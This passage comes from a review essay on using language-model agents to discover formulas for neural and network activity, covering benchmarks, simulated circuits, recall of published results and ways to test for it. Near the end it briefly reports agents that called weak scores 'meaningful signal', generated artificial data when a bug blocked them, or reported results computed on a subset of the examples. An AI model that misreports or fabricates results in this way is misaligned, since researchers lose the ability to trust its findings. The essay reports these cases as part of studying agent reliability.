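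Finding these regions mostly requires testing enough inputs. The finite intervals are at least 5 units wide, so 52 evenly spaced inputs would include at least one in each interval. For functions that respond to a concept, GPT-4 tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a narrow concept like arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues supplied ten starting words, two of them relevant, GPT-4's success rate rose from 56% to 89%.

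### Newer tests and stricter scores

No one appears to have published a rerun of FIND with current models, so GPT-4's results are mainly of historical interest. The nearest recent evidence is *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which language models rebuild a hidden digital circuit by sending signals to its pins. GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely in 12 of 36 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 14, while four Chinese models never did. GPT-6 Astra probed the circuit 61 times in a typical trial, and each probe could test many signals, whereas GPT-4 averaged about four exchanges per function in FIND. Current models evidently experiment much more, but rebuilding a circuit is a different task from describing a tuning curve, so these success rates don't show how the models would do on FIND.

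Some newer benchmarks also examine the proposed formula itself. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) includes hidden utility functions from economics, and a language model judges whether the answer has the right value of rho, which sets the exponent. This check would catch an error that might barely affect a measure of fit, such as the Gaussian's exponent of 2 for neurons in mouse visual cortex.

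Even when the true formula is known, it isn't always obvious what should count as finding it. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses two criteria on simulated problems. Strict recovery requires a formula with the same structure as the true one. Containment also accepts a more general formula that includes the true one as a special case. For example, if a neuron's true tuning curve were Gaussian, the stretched exponential, which includes the Gaussian, would pass containment but fail strict recovery. Containment is a reasonable standard if the optimizer then sets the extra constant to the right value, but it is a poor one for very flexible formulas, since a long enough sum of waves contains almost any periodic curve.

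### A simulated zebrafish

FIND's functions have one input and no memory. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, by three researchers at Google, describes a much more demanding test that uses an existing simulation of a larval zebrafish. The simulated fish has a body, eyes and a neural circuit that turns it to follow moving patterns, as real larvae do. People wrote the circuit's equations, and Gemini 3 Flash proposed programs to reproduce its activity.

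The programs had to predict 36 units, which fall into three groups. Eight early units receive motion signals from the eyes. They feed 24 late units, which combine signals from both eyes, and these feed four command units that control swimming and turning. Each early unit follows a simple rule:

h(t) = (1 − α) · h(t − 1) + α · s(t)

Here h is the unit's activity and s is its visual input passed through an S-shaped function. At each step, the activity moves 1% of the way towards s when the fish is resting and 0.2% when it is swimming. A late unit has no memory, and its activity is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the early units' activities. Four of the late units also have a term that is large only when two particular inputs are active together.

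The researchers recorded the circuit under four conditions: the pattern moved outward for both eyes, inward for both, outward for the left eye and inward for the right, or the reverse. They used three of these conditions for fitting, selection and an ordinary test, and held back the fourth entirely. Within those three, the test data came from later in the recordings than the fitting data.

A small example explains why the held-back condition matters. Imagine one unit that is active only when both eyes see inward motion and another that responds to the right eye alone:

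| Left eye | Right eye | Needs both eyes | Needs the right eye only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | Inward | Active | Active |
| Outward | Outward | Silent | Silent |
| Inward | Outward | Silent | Silent |
| Outward | Inward | Silent | Active |

The two units behave identically in the first three conditions and differ only in the fourth, so no amount of data from the first three can distinguish their formulas. A random split would test both formulas on those same three conditions, and both would get a perfect score.

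Gemini repeatedly edited earlier programs, producing up to 500 per search. An optimizer fitted each program's constants, and the program's score was its average error on validation data from the three fitted conditions. Each program predicted 256 steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, with the visual input and the fish's swimming state supplied at each step.

The researchers ran this search twice. The first search was free to use any connections between units. For the second, they added a description of the circuit to the prompt. It listed which early units connect to which late units, explained that late units don't depend on their own past, and specified which visual signal drives each early unit. It did not include the strength of any connection or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. These are the results for the program with the best validation score in each search:

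| Measure | Unconstrained | Constrained by the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the test data | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Error on the held-back condition | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in the response to a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in the response to a disturbance, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

All activities lie between 0 and 1, so the unconstrained program's average error was 0.005% of the full range on the ordinary test and 14% on the held-back condition. It had beaten standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on the ordinary test, so a researcher with only that test would have had good reason to trust it.

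To measure the connections, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each unit's current activity would alter every unit's next activity. They did the same for the true circuit and combined the differences between the two into one number. The unconstrained program largely missed the influence of the early units on the late ones. Instead, it predicted late units from the past activity of other late units, although the true circuit has no such connections. The constrained program recovered which early units excite or inhibit each late unit, and roughly how strongly.

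Some of this improvement came directly from the prompt, which ruled out the unconstrained program's most obvious mistake, connections among the late units. The search had to infer the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the activity, so those count as discoveries. The search also benefited from three conditions that recordings from a real brain don't offer: the supplied wiring was correct, the researchers could record every unit, and the inputs included the swimming state, which is partly random.

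The gap between the two winning programs is larger than the typical gap between the two searches. Among the 50 best programs from each search, the median error on the held-back condition was 0.0083 without the wiring constraint and 0.0003 with it, a ratio of about 28. For the two winners, the ratio was more than 500. The unconstrained program with the best validation score had an error on the held-back condition about 17 times its group's median, so selecting for small gains in validation accuracy may have increased the error there.

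The unconstrained programs recovered the connections poorly, however, with a median error of 7.58, nearly as bad as the winner's 8.33. Many of them therefore did tolerably well on the held-back condition despite having the wrong connections. The researchers treat a low error on new conditions as strong evidence of the right mechanism, but these figures suggest that the error has to be very low. Testing a formula on one held-back condition can show that it is wrong but can't prove it right.

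Both prompts warned Gemini that the test would include visual patterns absent from the fitting data and that the program must capture the underlying causal rules. The first search still failed. It scored programs only on familiar conditions and kept whatever improved the score.

### Programs that aren't compact formulas

These programs are all small neural networks that describe how activity changes over time, not formulas like a Gaussian or a helix. The constrained winner has about 100,000 adjustable constants, by a count from its published code, while the true circuit needs only a few hundred for the same 36 units. The winner is easier to interpret than its rival because its parts correspond to the circuit's three groups of units, but nobody could work out the true equations by reading its code.

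In both winning programs, a unit's next activity is a mixture of its previous activity and a target, much like the true equation for the early units. The unconstrained program adds a small correction and calculates the mixture and the target with a network that combines all 36 units. Gemini proposed a sensible outer form in both searches, but the programs differ in what can influence each unit, so a familiar expression in a proposed program is weak evidence that the rest of the program is right.

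When the researchers in the same study left the visual input out of the true equations, the equations predicted activity worse than a simple rule that every unit stays as it is. The predicted activity faded without the input, but the real activity continued because the fish was still watching a moving pattern. A search that lacked the visual input would have rejected the correct formula in favour of the simple rule. The same can happen with a neuron in a language model if a formula includes only one property of the input and the data vary in several.

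### Adding terms to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations

The best-known equations for a single biological neuron come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published them in 1952 after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

C · dV/dt = I − g_Na · m³h · (V − E_Na) − g_K · n⁴ · (V − E_K) − g_L · (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I the current the experimenter injects. The other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g sets the maximum size of a current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The gates m, h and n are variables between 0 and 1 that determine how far the channels are open. Each gate moves at its own speed towards a level that depends on the voltage.

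In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extend these equations. Their system, ModelSMC, keeps a population of programs, which Claude revises using comments on what went wrong with earlier versions. ModelSMC scores a formula by averaging the probability of the data over the whole range of plausible constants, whereas most of the systems described so far use only the best-fitting constants. Averaging automatically penalizes unnecessary constants, because a formula that fits the data for only a few values of its constants gets a low average.

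Claude started from a model with sodium, potassium and leak currents and tried to fit it better to ten recordings of real neurons. The most successful programs added slow potassium currents or a persistent sodium current, all of which physiologists already knew. A slow potassium current makes sense because it builds up during repeated firing and slows the firing down, as happens in many real neurons. However, several additions explained the recordings about equally well. Nobody knows the complete equations of those ten neurons, so the experiment can't show that Claude restored the missing terms.

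The result again depended on the choice of score. ModelSMC did better than a modified version of FunSearch, an earlier evolutionary system that uses a language model, when the score averaged over constants (25.2 against 29.0, lower is better), but the modified FunSearch did better when each program used its best-fitting constants (12.1 against 15.5). Each system did better on the type of score used in its own search.

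Wahl and colleagues came closer to a restoration test with a model of how the kidney regulates potassium. They replaced the formula for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. In every run, ModelSMC concentrated on a narrow family of formulas similar to the original, even though the data covered only four diets with five time points each. But scientists had chosen the original formula because it fitted data, so it isn't known to be true. Claude may also have seen it in training.

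In another of their tests, the system had to choose among 20 fixed formulas without a language model, and it reliably settled on the true one. This shows that the selection works if the true formula is among the candidates. A further test used data from a simulated epidemic in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. ModelSMC and FunSearch got nearly equal scores, but the scores measure how well the programs account for the data, which a program can do without having the true equations.

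### Correct values with the wrong dynamics

Simulated recordings from the original Hodgkin–Huxley equations allow a stricter test, because the gates' values and rates of change are known at every moment. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated current and voltage without giving them data on the gates. They did not use a language model. People chose a general structure with a few hidden variables, and an optimizer determined the rest.

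With three hidden variables, a simple decoder recovered the gates m, h and n with an average R² (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.995 on held-out recordings that used the same types of stimulus as the training data. On new types of stimulus, R² fell to 0.38, so the high score alone doesn't establish that the gates were rediscovered. With six hidden variables, R² on the new types rose to 0.84, even though three are enough in the true equations.

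Part of the apparent success came from the voltage, which the decoder received along with the hidden variables. The m gate follows the voltage almost immediately, and in experiments that held the voltage at chosen levels, the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976. Adding the hidden variables raised the R² above 0.99, so the model accounts for only that small increase.

Even then, the model's equations gave the wrong rate of change for m. Zang and colleagues split the error in a gate's rate of change into two parts:

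error in rate = −(error in value) / τ + remaining error

The first part comes from the error in the gate's value, and τ is the time the gate takes to respond. If the value is off by 0.01, this part is 0.002 per millisecond for a slow gate with τ = 5 milliseconds and 0.1 per millisecond, or 50 times as much, for a fast gate with τ = 0.1 milliseconds. The remaining error can add to the first part or cancel it, so two models with equally accurate values can have very different dynamics.

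The same gap can arise in a language model when a formula for one layer's activations is right but the formula for how the next layer changes them is wrong.

### Five laws of gravity

The most striking mismatch between prediction and formula comes from planetary orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Every orbit followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force depends on two masses and the distance r between them:

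F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The team then trained the transformer further to predict the size of this force. They applied it to five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions in each sample. PySR proposed these formulas without a language model:

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
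| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Before scaling, those three can vary only between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force quadruples whenever the distance halves. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law from the model's predictions in every sample, so the search method could find the right formula when those predictions followed it.

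The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer hadn't learned a general law of force that it could apply after further training, but poor evidence that it calculates anything like cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). If its predictions follow no simple law in m₁, m₂ and r, PySR will still return whatever expression fits best, and a slightly different sample can produce a completely different expression. Vafa and colleagues therefore take the formulas a little too literally when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

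A transformer can predict orbits well without representing forces because orbits have regular shapes. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in transformers and other networks trained on the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a network often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right, which is all its original task required. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the orbit experiment by studying which built-in assumptions lead a transformer towards Newton's forces.

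The experiment suggests an easy check for activation formulas. A researcher can repeat the whole search on separate samples of inputs and see whether it returns the same formula. Refitting only the constants would not show whether the search would return a different formula.

### Better inputs, constraints and tests

These tests support three precautions for anyone fitting formulas to activations. The simplest is to vary the inputs, especially where rival formulas disagree. *LLM-ACES* (2026) has a language model propose equations for a changing system, then uses those equations to help choose which new measurements to collect. Most earlier systems with language models worked with whatever data they received. Artificial networks are well suited to this approach because running another input takes very little computation. For example, a program comparing the helix with the one-circle-per-digit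 formula could concentrate on pairs such as 39 and 40. Other properties of the input, such as the wording of the prompt, should also vary, or the formula may leave out something that matters.

Structural constraints helped most in the zebrafish study, and they are easier to apply to artificial networks than to brains because a researcher knows every connection in a language model and its exact strength. Kantamneni and Tegmark used some of this knowledge when they derived the form of their neuron formula from the helix and the architecture. A language model proposing formulas could receive the same information, such as which earlier features strongly affect a neuron. However, a wrong constraint could exclude the right formula. A control in which Gemini received a scrambled list of connections would make the zebrafish study more informative, because it would separate the benefit of correct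 wiring from the benefit of having fewer connections to fit.

Finally, the test should hold back a whole condition instead of a random fraction of the data. For a number formula, this could mean fitting on arithmetic prompts and testing on ordinary sentences, or leaving out all the numbers from 80 to 99. For a mouse neuron, the tuning curve could be fitted at one contrast and tested at another. The height of the curve would probably need refitting, but its exponent should stay the same if the formula is right. The test should also include several of the best formulas. If they fit the original data equally well but disagree under the new condition, a researcher can tell that most of them are wrong without knowing the true formula.

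## Whether a formula was discovered or remembered

The sinusoids for modular addition have been public since 2023 and the helix since 2025, so a recent language model might name either formula without inferring it from the data. A correct formula is just as good if the model remembered it, but success on a famous network would then be weak evidence of how the model would do on a neuron that nobody has studied.

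### A circuit that Claude already knew

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran into this problem with an agent that explains circuits in words rather than equations. A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together perform one task. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received example prompts and a list of the circuit's parts. For each part, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. It made an average of 14 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped the parts with similar roles.

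The explanations matched the published ones for six circuits fairly well. The team then asked Claude what it knew about one of these circuits, without letting it run any experiments. This circuit, in GPT-2, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude listed the circuit's attention heads by layer and number and described what each does. GPT-5, which the team used to judge the explanations, also recalled the circuit.

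The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this recall. Claude didn't mention recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For another circuit, which tracks the objects in several boxes, Claude showed no direct recall but guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies. The explanations hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then became much worse. An agent working only from memory wouldn't have been affected, so the experiments mattered. The lack of change at lower noise levels is ambiguous, because a half-and-half mixture still contains the original pattern at half strength.

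They also propose a way to evaluate an agent without relying on a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. The experimenter swaps the weights that determine what a head attends to, then separately those that determine what it copies, and averages the two effects to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads in the same group when the distance between them is small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the Mary-and-John circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.

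This method doesn't rely on human explanations, which can be wrong. In one circuit, researchers had described a head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts. However, the method can't detect recall, since Claude would also score 0.21 if it had remembered the experts' groups. Patching in a formula's values can't detect recall either, because it tests the formula and not how the proposer found it.

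### Unfamiliar circuits

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of recall by using 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. They left out the Mary-and-John task for this reason. Their agent, HyVE, observes a part of the network, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on that part. These are the results with four language models:

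| Model | Correct type of role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct overall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The description scores are therefore more informative, and they show that many explanations were partly or wholly wrong.

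An agent can also guess an explanation it has never read. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An agent that knows a network adds numbers modulo 97 could similarly guess that the formulas involve sinusoids.

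HyVE was also tested on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The paper describing this circuit came out after the language models' reported training cutoffs, although earlier work on addition in Llama was already public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. This is good evidence that agents can help explain arithmetic in a real language model, but they described what the parts do, such as moving a number to the last token, and didn't fit equations to activations.

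### Rerunning the experiments

A reader of an agent's report can't easily tell whether the conclusion came from the agent's experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a checker that reads the report, reruns the code, and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data. The team applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Agents replicated published work in ten of them and explored open questions in another ten, and people carried out the remaining ten.

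More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had an inconsistency in their reasoning or evidence. In one replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only some of the examples. The checker agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the items. Agreement fell to about 45% when the checker could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report.

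The checker found 67 of the 87 problems the reviewers had identified and 51 they had missed. The 51 may be somewhat inflated, because an item counted as a failure if the checker failed it in any of three runs. The reviewers were also three of the study's researchers, and only one was assigned to each project.

Reruns are most useful when an agent remembers a conclusion and attaches it to experiments that don't support it. If the remembered formula is correct and the agent tested it properly, the rerun will also succeed.

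### Claude's experiments on modular addition

The only documented run of a language model fitting formulas to arithmetic networks appears to be in *All You Need Is Momentum* (Claude, 2026), a paper on a personal website. According to the paper, Claude chose the topic, ran 131 experiments and wrote the text in a single session, without human guidance on what to try. Most of the networks learned addition modulo 97.

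Claude used the published account of the sinusoids from early on and cites Nanda and colleagues for it, so this work did not test whether Claude could discover them. In one experiment, Claude gave a network the products cos(2πka/97) · cos(2πkb/97), and the network answered unseen questions correctly after one training step. In its own review, Claude called this metric gaming because the network no longer had to learn the sinusoids.

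Claude did later test the remembered formula against a network's activations. It had reduced the network to a very simple form:

scores = W · (E[a] ⊙ E[b]) + constants

E[a] is the learned vector for the number a, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The Fourier formula explained only 53% of the variance in the activations, so Claude concluded that the network was "only about half a Fourier computer" and that the usual explanation was overstated.

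The measurement is a point in the agent's favour, because it reported a poor fit to a famous formula. The conclusion goes too far, though. Suppose that one entry of E[a] contains two equally strong waves, cos(w₁a) + cos(w₂a). Multiplying it by the same entry for b gives

cos(w₁a) · cos(w₁b) + cos(w₂a) · cos(w₂b) + cos(w₁a) · cos(w₂b) + cos(w₂a) · cos(w₁b)

All four products have the same variance and are uncorrelated over the full set of pairs. A formula with only the first two would therefore explain exactly 50% of the variance, even though the entry consists entirely of sinusoids. Claude attributes the poor fit to mixed products of this kind, which suggests adding them to the formula, but it did not add them or patch the formula's values into the network.

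The paper also claims that Adam is the only optimizer that produces grokking, although Gromov's networks had grokked with plain gradient descent. Claude cites Gromov's paper for something else, so an agent can have access to a result and still not use it.

A method that doesn't begin with a formula avoids the problem of recall. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes one such automated method, ACE, and reports that ACE found rotations in three transformers trained on addition modulo 53 without anyone specifying the mechanism in advance.

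### Equations that models can't simply recite

Researchers who study equation discovery have tried to prevent recall by changing the problems. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that LLM-SR often reached a low error in a single pass on the equations from Feynman's lectures, which suggests memory more than search. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore assembled 239 less familiar problems in *LLM-SRBench*.

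Of the 239 problems, 111 are known equations solved for a different variable. For example, F = Gm₁m₂/r² becomes r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. A problem about a chemical's concentration A might combine the standard term −kA² with kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which GPT-4o proposed. GPT-4o also checked whether the combinations were new, and two experts checked whether they were plausible.

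Language models that saw only the problem descriptions, without data, found at most 7% of the rewritten equations and almost none of the partly invented ones, so memory alone was clearly not enough. With data, the best system found the correct form of 31.5% of the rewritten equations. The best result on the partly invented equations was 28.1%, but only for problems in materials science.

Later results depend heavily on the type of problem and the measure:

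- On the rewritten equations, *Think like a Scientist* (2026) reports 42.3% for an agent given three attempts at each problem. PySR, which has no knowledge of physics to recall, got 37.8%, more than LLM-SR or a single attempt by the agent.
- *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found single-digit percentages for the methods it tested, with GPT-5 judging whether the form was correct.
- On the partly invented equations, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports 12.7% for its best system and 5.2% for PySR.
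- Predictions are easier to get right than forms. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A-SR*, reached an average of 48.3% on the partly invented equations when they required predictions within 1%, though this figure averages results on training and validation data.

These percentages don't measure how much a language model's scientific knowledge contributes. An equation can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tested this on 129 partly invented equations. They wrote a fixed list of terms, including powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and sines, without using the variables' meanings. A simple search then added up to five terms to a formula, one at a time, and refitted all the constants after each addition. They ran the same search with terms from a language model, which saw either the real names of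 the variables or anonymous ones such as x₁:

| Source of terms | Accurate within 1% | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, real names | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, anonymous names | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Fixed list and language model, real names | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Polynomials only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Polynomials and language model, real names | 58.1% | 10.1% |
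| Polynomials and language model, anonymous names | 49.8% | 5.0% |

The language model added almost nothing useful to the full list. Its terms gave accurate predictions when the list's did not in only three of 516 paired runs. But it helped a great deal when the list contained only polynomials, and it did better with real names, so its knowledge was useful when the list was incomplete. Yao and colleagues point out that the result applies to these problems and this search, and doesn't show that language models are unnecessary in general.

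The same comparison would be informative for activations. If a fixed list of functions that includes sines and cosines fits a neuron's activations as well as a language model's proposals do, the fit is not evidence that the language model contributed an idea.

### The value of remembering

The stretched exponential for mouse neurons is not on the fixed list used by Yao and colleagues, which has no functions with a free power inside an exponential. The function was apparently new to neuroscience, so the language model probably didn't copy it from a paper on tuning curves, though it may have remembered it from another science. People also make discoveries by borrowing functions from other sciences, and banning remembered functions would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

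Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* gives an example from genetics. An AI specialist who saw a genomics model behave differently at the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA might not know what they had in common. An agent easily recognized them as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends. It used established knowledge to interpret a pattern in a new model.

Another of the company's examples is harder to judge. Its agent found a feature related to ribosomal RNA in the same genomics model that Goodfire's researchers had already described in a preprint. Goodfire presents this as a rediscovery but doesn't report testing whether the agent was recalling the earlier description.

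Prior knowledge is riskier when an agent is biased toward positive results. Goodfire found that its agents sometimes described a weak score as "meaningful signal", or generated artificial data when a bug kept them from finishing. An agent whose prior knowledge favors sinusoids might similarly accept a poor sinusoidal fit, so it should have to report how well other formulas fit.

### A test for recall

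Changing the task can make a remembered formula fail. In modular multiplication, for instance, earlier researchers saw waves of all frequencies, without the few strong ones typical of addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found the missing structure by replacing each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
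| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6, and the sinusoids are simple waves in the exponent rather than in the number. A language model that had learned only the formula for addition would have had to find this change of variable. The solution is now public, so newer models may have memorized it too.

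A private version of the task would last longer. Suppose a researcher secretly renames the numbers 0 to 112 at random and trains a network to add them under their new names. If the network looks up a separate vector for each number, the names make no difference to how it learns. Claude confirmed something similar when it renamed only the answers, which didn't affect learning. The formula for a wave is now

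x(a) = A · cos(2πk · s(a)/113 − φ)

where s(a) is the number's original position. The usual formula has a in place of s(a), and it would fit badly. Even with the best of the 56 frequencies, it would explain only about 8% of the variance of such a wave on average. An agent that examined several neurons together could find that the numbers form a circle, read off their order, and recover the formula. It could not get the order from a paper.

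The researcher should also ask the agent for a formula before showing it any data, and again after showing it shuffled activations. If the agent proposes the same sinusoids each time, its answer doesn't depend on the measurements. Running PySR on the same data would show whether the problem needs a language model.

Renaming prevents a model from reciting the exact formula, but remembering that modular addition produces circles could still help it. Testing whether it can find a new kind of solution requires a network that nobody has explained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* offers candidates, including a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. With no accepted answer, researchers would have to test a proposed formula by checking its predictions on new inputs and patching its values into the network.
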